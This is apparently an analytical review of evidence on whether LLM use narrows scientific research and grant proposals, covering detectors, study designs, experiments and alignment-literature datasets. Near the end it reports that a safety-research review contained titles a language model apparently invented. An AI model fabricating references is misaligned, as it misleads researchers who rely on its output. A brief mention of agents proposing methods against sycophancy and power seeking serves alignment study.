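The estimates depend heavily on which model rewrites the reference abstracts and what instructions it receives. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated 35% and 18%. When Kusumegi and colleagues switched to an older model from the same family, the estimates rose so much that they had to raise their threshold from 0.1 to 0.3. The old and new estimates correlated at only 0.55 to 0.58. A detector built on one model may therefore become less accurate as researchers move to newer ones.

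Authors can also hide their use of AI by removing words associated with it. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common in abstracts from April 2024, just after researchers had named them as signs of ChatGPT, while the more ordinary "significant" kept rising. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, attribute the fall to authors avoiding these words rather than to a new model, because OpenAI did not release its next one until May. People may also pick up words that a model overuses from their reading, and a detector would then count prose they wrote themselves as LLM-assisted.

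Detectors easily miss light editing by AI. When Kusumegi and colleagues tested two other detectors on texts that mixed human and model-written sentences in known proportions, both flagged only the texts with the most model-written sentences. AI use in an abstract may also differ from AI use in the rest of the paper. The correlation between estimates from abstracts and from introductions was 0.59 for papers on arXiv and 0.45 for those on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology.

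When a paper has several authors, it is unclear which of them used the model. Kusumegi and colleagues counted every author of a flagged paper as an adopter. On bioRxiv, however, 84% of first and last authors reported a leading role in the writing, compared with 20% of other authors. Kusumegi and colleagues found similar results when they counted only the authors who had done the writing.

If errors in labelling authors as AI users or non-users are random, they make the two groups look more alike. Suppose 90% of the authors labelled as users and 30% of those labelled as non-users really use a model. The groups then differ by 60 percentage points in actual use, so a comparison will show only about 60% of the true effect. But the errors are probably not random. Fluent English writers may be better at removing a model's unusual phrases, in which case a disproportionate number of them will be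 labelled as non-users.

### Difference-in-differences

Researchers who use AI differ from those who don't in many ways unrelated to AI. A difference-in-differences analysis removes stable differences by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose the average age of adopters' references falls from 8 years before adoption to 7.2 afterwards, while that of non-adopters' references falls from 9 to 8.6. The declines are 0.8 and 0.4 years, so the estimated effect of adoption is −0.4 years, and the initial one-year gap between the groups doesn't affect it.

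The estimate is correct only if, without the model, adopters would have changed as much as non-adopters did. Analysts cannot test this parallel-trends assumption directly, because they cannot observe how adopters' careers would have gone without the model. They instead check whether the two groups were changing in parallel before adoption. This check supports the assumption but does not prove it, because something else could separate the groups at the same time. For example, early adopters might also be the people most likely to follow a new funding programme.

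Researchers adopt LLMs at different times, so analysts often line up their records by months before or after first detected use. Non-adopters have no such date, so Kusumegi and colleagues gave each one a random date between January 2023 and June 2024.

### Output and references after adoption

Kusumegi and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints dated January 2018 to June 2024 from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a social science server. They excluded the main AI categories, which were growing unusually fast, and followed authors who had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. After authors adopted AI, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to non-adopters.

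The way the study identifies adopters could produce part of this increase. Suppose all authors post papers at random times, averaging two a year, and the detector flags a random fifth of all papers from 2023 onwards. Authors who post more papers are more likely to be flagged, so those who are never flagged post fewer, 1.6 a year on average. After their first flagged paper, the other authors still average two a year. Adoption then seems to raise output by 25%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The two groups would look alike before the adoption date, so a check of earlier trends would not reveal the problem.

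Kusumegi and colleagues exclude the month of the first flagged paper when they calculate the overall increase, which removes a more obvious bias but not this one. They acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity. The artificial gain is larger in groups with more flagged papers, so it may also contribute to the especially large increases, up to 89.3%, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Analysts could estimate the artificial gain by flagging random papers from 2019 and repeating the analysis.

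This bias matters less for references, because the outcome is what authors cite in the papers they do post. Kusumegi and colleagues linked the preprints to 101.6 million citations. After adopting AI, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though the change was not statistically significant on SSRN. The works they cited were 0.379 years younger and had 2.34% fewer citations.

A separate analysis does not need a detector because it uses a chatbot's release date, which is the same for everyone, rather than the dates when individual authors appeared to adopt a model. In February 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million visits to compare people who reached arXiv through Bing with people who came from Google, before and after the release. Relative to Google users, Bing users opened 26.3% more books and chose documents that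 were less cited and about two months newer. Not every Bing search involved the chatbot, so the estimates are probably too low.

The agreement between the two analyses is fairly good evidence that early chatbots did not simply push researchers towards famous papers. Kusumegi and colleagues also describe the shift as one towards more diverse knowledge, but their outcomes do not establish this, because they measure the average age, type and popularity of references and not whether different authors cite different works. If every adopter added the same recent, little-known book, these measures would change in the direction the study found while the field's references converged. The pooled effective number of cited works would settle the question, and the data for it already exist.

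*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reuses these adoption data to study another property of references. It keeps only authors with a minimum number of papers both before and after the adoption date. This is sensible because the non-adopters might otherwise include people who have stopped publishing.

### Distance from funded work in grant proposals

Researchers write proposals before they do most of the work, so an influence on ideas should appear in proposals earlier than in papers. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential proposals from two US universities, including rejected and pending ones. About 1,600 were to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also analysed the public abstracts of about 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards. All the grants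 had start dates from 2021 to 2025.

To measure how distinctive a proposal was, Qian and colleagues calculated the average cosine distance between its SPECTER2 embedding and those of all the abstracts the same agency had funded the previous year. They ranked these distances within each year from 0 to 100. They then compared each investigator's proposals with one another, which removes stable differences between investigators in ability, style and subject.

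Abstracts with more LLM-like text were closer to recently funded work in all four datasets. Abstracts at the 75th percentile of estimated LLM use ranked lower in distance from that work than those at the 25th, by about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. The difference is modest, since 5 points near the middle of a bell-shaped distribution is about an eighth of a standard deviation.

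Wording is unlikely to explain the shift. GPT-3.5 rewrote 6,000 of each agency's 2021 abstracts, and their average distance from the previous year's grants hardly changed. This test is quite strong because abstracts with clear LLM use typically had an α of 0.10 to 0.15, so a complete rewrite contains roughly seven to ten times as much model-written text. If wording had caused the shift, rewriting should have produced a much larger one. The test doesn't show whether rewriting brings abstracts closer to one another, because they can all move in a common direction without getting closer to the previous year's grants.

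The result is more sensitive to the detector. Estimates of LLM use based on Claude and Llama broadly reproduced the findings, but the link between LLM use and distinctiveness was not statistically significant with estimates based on Gemini. Qian and colleagues suggest that the Gemini model was too recent to resemble the tools applicants used in 2023. That is plausible, but the Claude model also came out after 2023, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

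Even if the association is real, it is unclear which way the causation runs. An investigator may write an ambitious proposal by hand and use a model to draft a routine renewal. Comparing proposals by the same investigator cannot control for this choice. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) presents the result as causal, whereas Qian and colleagues call it a correlation.

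NIH applicants who went from low to high LLM use had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher. NIH awards with high use led to about 5% more papers, but not clearly to more papers among the most cited 5%. At the NSF, LLM use had no detectable link with success or output. Selection at the NIH could therefore make funded research less varied even if submitted ideas stay equally varied.

The ranks cannot show whether the agencies' portfolios narrowed over time, because they are defined so that they average about 50 every year. Qian and colleagues also found the association with unranked distances, but their model still removes any change common to all grants in a year. Their conclusion that the portfolio is moving towards the centre of recent work is a reasonable inference from rising LLM use, but they did not measure the movement directly.

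### Novelty in Information Systems journals

An analyst can avoid detectors by comparing groups that probably use LLMs to different degrees. In *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, Safari and Babaei compared 5,433 articles whose first authors worked in countries where English is not dominant with 8,414 from English-dominant countries. The articles came from 44 journals and were published between 2020 and 2025. LLM use does seem to differ between such groups. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 72% of biomedical papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority used LLMs in 2025, compared with 37% of those from other countries.

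The outcome was semantic novelty, based on an article's distance from its ten nearest neighbours in the previous two years. After 2022, novelty in the non-English-dominant group fell by 0.176 standard deviations relative to the other group, or about 7 percentile points. The raw distances had a mean of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so the relative fall was roughly 0.0026, or about 4% of the average distance.

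Safari and Babaei standardised novelty separately for each year:

z = (distance − that year's mean) / that year's standard deviation

The researchers standardised distances within each year because nearest-neighbour distances shrink as a literature grows. But this removes any real trend along with the artificial one. Suppose three articles from 2022 have distances of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. Their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If three articles from 2025 have distances half that size, their z-scores are the same. The average z-score is zero every year, even if the field's novelty halves or doubles.

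The result therefore cannot show that Information Systems research as a whole became less novel, or even that the non-English-dominant group did in absolute terms. In the model without further controls, that group's average fell by 0.106 and the English-dominant group's rose by 0.062. Because the overall average is fixed, one group's average can fall only if the other's rises. Comparing each article with an equally large sample of earlier articles would have corrected for growth in the number of articles and preserved the trend over time.

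In the main model, the non-English-dominant group also had higher novelty before 2023, by 0.201 standard deviations, so the later change closed most of the gap. Editing could account for some of this narrowing. Holzwarth and colleagues found that LLM-associated words used to be much rarer in papers from countries without an English-speaking majority than in papers from countries with one, but were almost equally common in both by 2025. If the abstracts once differed partly in their English, a shared editing tool would make them more similar.

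The timing also fits editing better than new research ideas. When Safari and Babaei moved the start of the "after" period from 2023 to 2024, the estimate shrank from −0.176 to −0.137. It would shrink by about this much if the whole shift had already happened by 2023, because a quarter of the "before" years would then include the shift. Few projects that began with a suggestion from ChatGPT could have been published that soon, so the estimate should have grown if ideas were responsible.

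The only evidence for parallel trends is that the gap between the groups barely changed over two years before 2022. The set of authors publishing in the journals may also have changed. Among 1,079 authors who published both before and after 2022, the estimate was similar (−0.142) but too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.104).

### When individual novelty misses group convergence

All three studies attach a score to each paper, proposal or author and average it. Collective breadth is not an average of individual scores, because it depends on where people are relative to one another. Let c₀ be the centre of earlier work in embedding space and c the centre of the users' current papers x. Then

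average of ‖x − c₀‖² = average of ‖x − c‖² + ‖c − c₀‖²

The average squared distance of AI users' papers from the centre of earlier work equals their average squared distance from their own centre plus the squared distance between the two centres. The total can therefore stay the same while the users converge, if their centre moves far enough from that of earlier work to offset the fall in dispersion.

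| Situation | Users' dispersion | Squared distance between centres | Average squared distance from centre of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Users gather around a new subject | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Users return to older subjects but stay spread out | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

When AI users gather around a new subject, their dispersion falls by 30% but their distance from earlier work doesn't change. Their work looks less novel when they return to older subjects, even though they haven't converged. Qian and colleagues used a distance that behaves much like the last column, so their result is consistent with either a tighter cluster or a cluster of the same size that is closer to earlier work.

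There is some evidence that AI users are moving closer to current work but not to earlier work. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* compares the 1,000 computer-science abstracts from 2023 that were most likely to be LLM-written with the 1,000 least likely. The average distance to the nearest 2022 abstract was almost equal for the two groups, at 0.798 and 0.792, but the average distance to the nearest 2023 abstract was 0.748 for the LLM-like abstracts and 0.781 for the others. Comparing them only with earlier work would not have revealed this difference. However, wording could explain much of the gap, since LLM-edited abstracts from 2023 share a style that hardly any abstracts from 2022 have.

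Papers can resemble one another more in their text even when each cites a wider range of work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* found that LLM-assisted papers in health informatics were closer to the centres of their topics, but had longer reference lists that covered a wider range of topics.

### Spillovers and the shortage of non-users

Difference-in-differences also assumes that adoption by one group does not affect the other. This is unlikely to hold in research, because non-users read and review users' papers, collaborate with users and compete with them for grants. If models draw users towards a topic, non-users may follow because the topic is now active.

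Suppose AI models reduce users' dispersion by 6%, and non-users' dispersion falls by 4% because non-users follow the users. The comparison then finds an effect of 2 percentage points, although both groups have converged by more than that. Spillovers can also make the comparison overstate how much the field has narrowed, because non-users who leave a crowded topic for unusual ones widen the gap between the groups.

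As AI use spreads, there are also fewer non-users to compare with. Bianchini and Coroama cite a survey of more than 2,400 researchers in which 80% used general-purpose chatbots. They therefore treat every research team after November 2022 as exposed to AI and compare teams' behaviour with the earlier trend. This avoids having to find non-users, but it loses the main advantage of a comparison group, which is to show the effects of everything else that changed after 2022.

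Researchers who still don't use AI are unlikely to be typical. In 2025, estimated LLM use in biomedical papers was 85% for first authors in South Korea and 28% for those in the United Kingdom, so simply comparing users with non-users partly compares countries. Matching authors by country and career stage helps, but other differences can remain. Zheng and colleagues matched heavy and light users on these and other characteristics, but the heavy users had already worked in more fields before 2023.

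A detector also can't identify ideas that came from AI, the use that matters most for convergence, because it only detects help with writing. If this puts many researchers in the wrong group, a comparison could find little difference between the groups even if AI suggestions were narrowing the field considerably.

### Comparing dispersion within groups

A more informative comparison would measure how far users' papers are from one another, measure the same for matched non-users, and follow both over time. If D is a group's mean squared distance from its own centre, the estimate is

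(D after − D before) for users − (D after − D before) for non-users

If users' dispersion falls from 1.00 to 0.90 and non-users' falls from 1.00 to 0.96, users have converged by 0.06 more than non-users. This is still a difference-in-differences estimate and requires parallel trends, but dispersion is measured for a whole group rather than for each researcher.

The analyst should match AI users with non-users on the topics they worked on before 2023. Matching on later topics would remove any effect AI had on the choice of topic. Each group should keep the same members throughout, because dispersion could otherwise change when different people join. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, the analyst can randomly swap the labels "user" and "non-user" within matched pairs many times and check how often a difference at least as large appears.

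A shared LLM writing style could make AI users' papers look more alike, so the comparison should use claims extracted from the papers or include the rewriting check. It should also report the distance between the two groups' centres. If both groups become less spread out and move towards the same place, a spillover or a common cause is more likely than if only the AI users do.

Choosing which years to study involves a compromise. In 2023 many researchers still did not use AI, but few AI-suggested projects had been published. By the end of 2025 more of those projects had been published, but only about a tenth of biomedical papers showed no sign of LLM use.

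Zheng and colleagues already have much of the data for this comparison. They identified 244,062 authors whose papers from 2023 to 2025 had an average estimated LLM use above 0.15, and 211,911 with an average below 0.05. They compared how widely each author's work ranged, but not how much the authors within each group differed from one another. Many in the lower group have probably used an LLM to some extent, so this would compare heavy users with light users and probably understate the difference between using an LLM and not using one at all.

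## Brainstorming experiments and the size of effect to expect in the record

Experiments assign access to the model at random, which avoids the main weakness of comparing researchers who use AI with those who don't. But the participants are seldom scientists choosing what to study. Most of the evidence comes from short creative tasks, research ideas that models generate by themselves, and teams of AI agents.

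### People with and without a shared model

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one story idea or for up to five. Readers rated the stories by people with access to AI as more novel and more useful, but these stories were more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average similarity between a story and the centre of its group was 90.0 without AI, 90.8 with one idea and 90.7 with five. These differences of less than one point correspond to a fall in mean pairwise distance of roughly 8% with one idea and 7% with five, because for embeddings of length 1, the average cosine similarity between pairs is about the square of the average similarity to the centre.

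Most later experiments also found a loss of diversity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates the average loss at 0.86 standard deviations. The estimate comes from only six results with 1,017 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

The effect also depends on how the model contributes. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a repeat of the story experiment in which the AI ideas came from varied personas and similarity did not rise. There were only 97 stories, but the estimates were slightly negative and precise enough to make an increase as large as the original one unlikely. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), a model that made suggestions narrowed people's ideas for new uses of everyday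 objects but not their ideas for new products, and a model that asked questions broadened them.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for interpreting publications, because it separates ideas from wording. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors and short explanations of them. One group worked alone, a second received both metaphors and explanations from an AI model, and a third thought of their own metaphors and got AI help only with the explanations. When the AI supplied the metaphors, their average similarity to the centre of the pool rose by 0.036. When it helped only with the explanations, the rise was 0.007, indistinguishable from zero.

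The result changed when Dong and Yakura embedded the metaphors together with their explanations. The group that had help with explanations then showed a rise of 0.046, compared with 0.028 for the group with AI metaphors. An analyst with only the finished texts would have found convergence in both groups, although the ideas had converged in only one.

The loss of diversity was again modest. When the results are converted to mean pairwise distance, AI metaphors brought the native speakers' pool about 4% closer together and the non-native speakers' pool about 5%. Non-native speakers had the more varied pool when everyone worked alone, but Dong and Yakura no longer detected this advantage once the AI supplied the metaphors. The evidence that the advantage shrank is weak, because the two groups' losses did not differ statistically significantly.

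### After access ends

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports that people who had seen strategies from an LLM still produced more similar ideas in a later test phase without the LLM. If research works the same way, a scientist who has stopped consulting a model may still contribute to convergence. But the test phase was part of the same experiment, so the result is weak evidence about habits that last for months or years.

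*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the one very large experiment with scientists, did not measure diversity and mentions homogenisation only as a concern. The researchers studied 31,020 preprints and emailed authors LLM-written feedback on a random half. Feedback raised revisions within a month from 0.039 to 0.044 per paper. Among authors who had previously shown little sign of LLM use, average estimated LLM use in the following year's papers was 0.150 with feedback and 0.142 without.

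Anyone could still use their data for a clean test by comparing how spread out the two groups' later papers are, but the test would have little chance of detecting a difference. The groups differ by only 0.008 in estimated LLM use, and the feedback arrived after the authors had chosen their question and written the paper.

### Research ideas from language models

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model generate 4,000 short research ideas per topic. Only about 200 were non-duplicates, defined as having a similarity of at most 0.8 to every earlier idea. Yet expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64, compared with 4.84 for ideas from human researchers. A model can therefore produce ideas that look novel individually but give the same ideas to different users. There is no human figure to compare with the 200, because no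 group of people wrote 4,000 ideas on the same topic, and some repetition is inevitable in a pool that large.

A model repeats itself more when its earlier answers are not in its context. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a sharp drop in the diversity of product ideas when each came from a separate session. Researchers who consult the same model also work in separate sessions, so what it suggested to one is not in its context when it answers another.

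In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared models' research ideas with human ones. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of these works and proposed a new idea to compare with the published paper. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas into seven categories of motivation. The human ideas were as varied as if they were spread evenly across about six categories, and the models' ideas as if they were spread evenly across three or four. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate literatures or methods, compared with 12% of the human ones.

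This is convergence in approach, and it would mostly not show up in topic shares because both sets of ideas started from the same literature. The human ideas had an advantage, since they came from finished papers that had passed peer review, while the models made a single attempt. Extra reasoning made the ideas even more concentrated in both models that Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested with it.

Models suggest more varied research directions when they are given the researcher's background. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, gave a model the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked it for one research direction for each. Twenty received distinct directions. The other four formed two pairs whose directions were near-duplicates, all about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis.

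In a larger group of 95 researchers, the average similarity was 0.331 between two suggested directions and 0.704 between a direction and its nearest neighbour. Xu and colleagues then used a method that penalises overlap between researchers, which lowered these averages to 0.294 and 0.608. Measured as distance (one minus similarity), the overall mean rose by about 6% and the nearest-neighbour mean by 32%. The overall mean changes little when a few people receive almost the same suggestion, because most pairs are unrelated.

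### Parallel AI alignment researchers

In two experiments, AI agents did alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude in parallel on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, and the team tracked the entropy across agents. Agents that chose their own direction soon converged on a few families, such as self-training. When each agent started with a different direction, the ideas stayed varied and the results were better. These directions could be vague. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the examples of suggesting interpretability tools to one agent and data reweighting to another.

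Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, examined 1,601 training methods that agents proposed for ten kinds of misbehaviour. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across the ten problems, the entropy of the distribution of methods across families stayed near half its maximum and drifted down slightly. Each problem had seven to ten families, so this is about the entropy of three equally used families.

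An LLM judge nevertheless rated the winning methods about as novel as proposals from experienced human researchers, giving them 39 and 42 on the two problems, compared with 36 and 41 for the human proposals. Novelty scores for individual proposals would therefore not have shown how similar the proposals were to one another.

The shared model is only one possible cause of this convergence. The agents could read one another's results, competed on the same benchmarks, and had about 30 minutes on one processor to train each method. Human teams might also converge under those conditions, and neither experiment included a parallel human team for comparison. The results are direct evidence about AI agents but only suggestive evidence about people who consult a model.

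Textual variety can hide this kind of convergence. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research agents that edit very different lines of code while increasingly attempting the same kind of change. The paper therefore measures textual differences between edits separately from the entropy of their mechanisms.

### How little reaches the field's average

In most of these experiments, everyone in the AI group has access to the model. In a research field, papers that take their direction from a model (AI-led papers) are mixed with papers that do not (human-led papers). If p is the share of AI-led papers, the field's mean pairwise distance is

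D = (1 − p)²·Dhh + 2p(1 − p)·Dha + p²·Daa

Here Dhh is the mean distance between two human-led papers, Dha between a human-led and an AI-led paper, and Daa between two AI-led papers. The coefficient of each term is the probability of drawing that kind of pair at random.

Suppose the mean distance is 0.8 between two AI-led papers (Daa) and 1 for every other pair (Dhh and Dha). When a fifth of papers are AI-led, only 4% of pairs consist of two AI-led papers, and the field's mean distance falls by 0.8%. When half are AI-led, these pairs make up 25% and the fall is 5%. Because the effect grows with the square of the AI-led share (p), convergence is nearly invisible in the field's average during the early years of adoption, even if it is already strong among AI-led papers.

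The result depends heavily on Dha. The table shows the change in the field's mean distance when Dhh is 1 and Daa is 0.8.

| Share of AI-led papers | Dha = 0.9 | Dha = 1.0 | Dha = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.0% | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| 20% | −4.0% | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50% | −10.0% | −5.0% | 0.0% |
| 80% | −16.0% | −12.8% | −9.6% |

With cosine or straight-line distance, Dha cannot be smaller than the average of Dhh and Daa, which is 0.9 here. With cosine distance, it equals that average when AI-led and human-led papers have the same centre. This would happen if models steered authors towards the field's mainstream, and it is the easiest case to detect. If models instead draw authors to a subject far from the field's usual work, Dha can exceed 1. The field then appears to broaden at first, and its mean distance returns to the starting level only when half of the papers are AI-led.

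The experiments give some idea of Daa. In the story and metaphor tasks, the mean distance fell by 4 to 8% for people who could use AI ideas, which suggests a Daa of 0.92 to 0.96. Unedited model output is much more uniform. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) divided the mean distance between model-written texts by the mean distance between human-written ones, which gives Daa when Dhh is 1. The ratio was 0.18 for advertising slogans by GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for short stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they compared only the plots, the ratio for Claude rose to 0.59, so some of the uniformity was in how the stories were told.

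Values this low are unlikely in a research field, because everyone in the experiments had the same task, while scientists bring their own subjects, data and training to the model. If Daa is 0.95 and Dha is 1, the field's mean distance falls by 0.2% when a fifth of papers are AI-led and by 1.25% when half are. The true share of AI-led papers, p, is unknown because estimates of LLM use mostly reflect editing.

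### From suggestion to published paper

Many suggestions never become papers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from an LLM. Scores for the LLM ideas dropped significantly more than scores for the expert ideas once reviewers could judge the finished projects. Outside an experiment, researchers might abandon such projects and journals might reject them.

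Suppose 30% of new projects start from a model's suggestion but are half as likely as others to be published. They then make up about 18% of published papers. With Daa at 0.8 and Dha at 1, mean distance falls by 0.6%, compared with 1.8% if all projects were equally likely to be published. Researchers also adapt an idea as they work on it, which should move AI-led papers further apart. Filtering can instead bring them closer together if the surviving suggestions are all of one kind, for example because reviewers favour the same fashionable method.

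Researchers also use different models, and these could pull them in different directions. With m equally popular models,

Daa = (1/m)·Dw + (1 − 1/m)·Db

where Dw is the mean distance between papers led by the same model and Db between papers led by different models. Take four models, with Dw at 0.8. If Db is 1, Daa is 0.95, and the fall when half the field is AI-led is 1.25% instead of 5%. If Db is 0.85, Daa is 0.84 and the fall is still 4.1%.

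The available evidence suggests that different models tend to produce similar ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that ideas from a Qwen and a DeepSeek model for the same paper had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 between each model's idea and the human one. All nine models in that study overproduced ideas that connect existing work. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, narrowed the range of solutions, but a model specialised in climate questions preserved more of that range. A field whose members use several general-purpose chatbots may therefore converge almost as much as one that relies on a single chatbot, while specialised tools could keep the field's ideas more varied.

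### Planting a known signal

Before interpreting a flat trend, an analyst should find out how much convergence the indicators could have detected. One way is to take papers from before ChatGPT, say from 2015 to 2019, and add a known amount of convergence to some of them. Several methods of adding it are possible, and each tests different indicators.

The simplest experiment is to move the embeddings of a random share p of the papers 20% of the way towards a common point. The straight-line distances among the moved papers then shrink by exactly 20%, as in the example with Daa at 0.8. Dha depends on where the common point is, so the analyst should try one near the field's centre and others farther out.

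Moving embeddings does not change topic labels or reference lists. To test those too, the analyst can replace a share of the papers with real papers on a few favoured topics, taken from a separate reserve so that no paper appears twice. A more realistic but more laborious option is to give a model the earlier works behind each chosen paper, as Chen, Zhao and Cohan did, and replace that paper's abstract with the model's own idea. This also adds LLM wording, so the analyst needs a second version in which the same model only polishes the original abstracts.

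Indicators can respond very differently to the same planted signal. Suppose a field has 100 equally common topics, the distance between two papers is 1 if their topics differ and 0 if they match, and a growing share of papers moves to five of the topics.

| Share of papers moved | Effective number of topics | Change in mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 94 | −0.2% |
| 20% | 81 | −0.8% |
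| 50% | 40 | −4.8% |

The effective number of topics falls by almost a fifth when the mean distance has fallen by less than 1%. But if the five topics are new to the field, the effective number rises at first, to 103 when a tenth of the papers have moved. A larger percentage change is not necessarily easier to detect, because the indicator that shows it may also vary more from year to year for other reasons.

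The analyst has to measure each indicator's ordinary variation, which can be done by repeating the procedure with nothing planted. It is better to compare real neighbouring years than random halves of one year's papers, because the halves show only sampling error, while neighbouring years also differ in their conferences, funding and fashions. An indicator's detection limit is then the smallest planted share that moves it outside its ordinary range in, say, 80% of repetitions.

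### How many papers a test needs

The chance that a test detects an effect of a given size is its statistical power. For mean pairwise distance, the number of papers matters much more than the number of pairs. In a set of 1,000 papers, one unusual paper affects 999 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change δ between two years at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs roughly

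n = 2 × (5.6σ / δ)²

papers in each year. Here σ is how much papers differ in their average distance from all the others, expressed as a standard deviation. If σ is 5% of the mean distance, detecting a fall of 5% takes about 63 papers a year, a fall of 0.8% about 2,450, and a fall of 0.2% about 39,200. With Dha at 1, these are the falls for AI-led shares of 50, 20 and 10%. Halving the share from 20 to 10% makes the effect four times smaller and the necessary sample 16 times larger.

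This calculation is optimistic because it covers only sampling error. Adding more papers does not help distinguish convergence caused by AI from a real drift in the field's subjects that has nothing to do with AI.

Convergence is easier to detect where AI-led papers are concentrated. If they make up 60% of the papers by heavy LLM users, the mean distance within that group falls by 7.2%, nine times the fall in a field where their share is 20%. This favours measuring dispersion separately for users and non-users. Nearest-neighbour distances are also worth including in the planted-signal test, since they can reveal small clusters that have little effect on the mean.

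Any study that finds no convergence should report the smallest fall in mean distance it could have detected. If Daa is 0.8 and Dha is 1, the mean distance falls by 3.2% in a field where 40% of papers are AI-led. A study that can detect only falls of 5% or more would probably miss that convergence.

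## Alignment papers and forum posts since 2023

Nobody appears to have measured whether language models are narrowing AI alignment research. The studies of preprints, biomedical papers and grant proposals do not report alignment separately. The collections that do cover alignment can show how work is distributed over topics, and some could support a first test, but they do not record who used a model.

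### Collections of papers and posts

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research. For comparison, they added 28,259 posts from LessWrong, the larger discussion site connected to it. They embedded the papers and Alignment Forum posts with SPECTER, the predecessor of the model that Hao and colleagues used. They then clustered them into five groups, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment (which includes language models), AI governance and value alignment.

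The five groups contain between 383 and 988 articles each, which corresponds to 4.8 effective topics out of a possible 5. The analyst chooses the number of groups and the program tends to make them similar in size, so this figure is not evidence of a broad field. The collection also ends in mid-2022, so it can only serve as a baseline.

The way a collection of papers is assembled can easily produce a false trend. In the collection compiled by Kirchner and colleagues, the number of arXiv papers at first seemed to drop sharply after 2019, apparently because they had extended an older list by hand and missed recent work. The decline disappeared after they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. But a classifier trained on older papers is more likely to miss new ones on unfamiliar subjects, which would make recent research look narrower than it was.

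A public dataset from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety and assigned each of these to one of 17 topics. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

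The conference dataset leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts. An annual review of technical safety research covers some of these. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers went through a year of Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers on alignment, and sorted about 800 links into research agendas. Excluding the lists for individual companies, 74 agendas have 2 to 57 outputs each. The largest are assorted red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults), sparse coding (breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable features) and capability evaluations. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. One reader found three outputs whose titles a language model had apparently invented, which is a problem for anyone planning to embed the titles.

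*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author started from about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read these and tag those that seemed to be about safety. A new line of work that rarely cites the original 350 would be missing, so the database is a poor source for detecting whether the field is broadening. It also contains few posts. The Alignment Research Dataset includes both papers and posts and could fill this gap, but its maintainer says the public copy is out of date.

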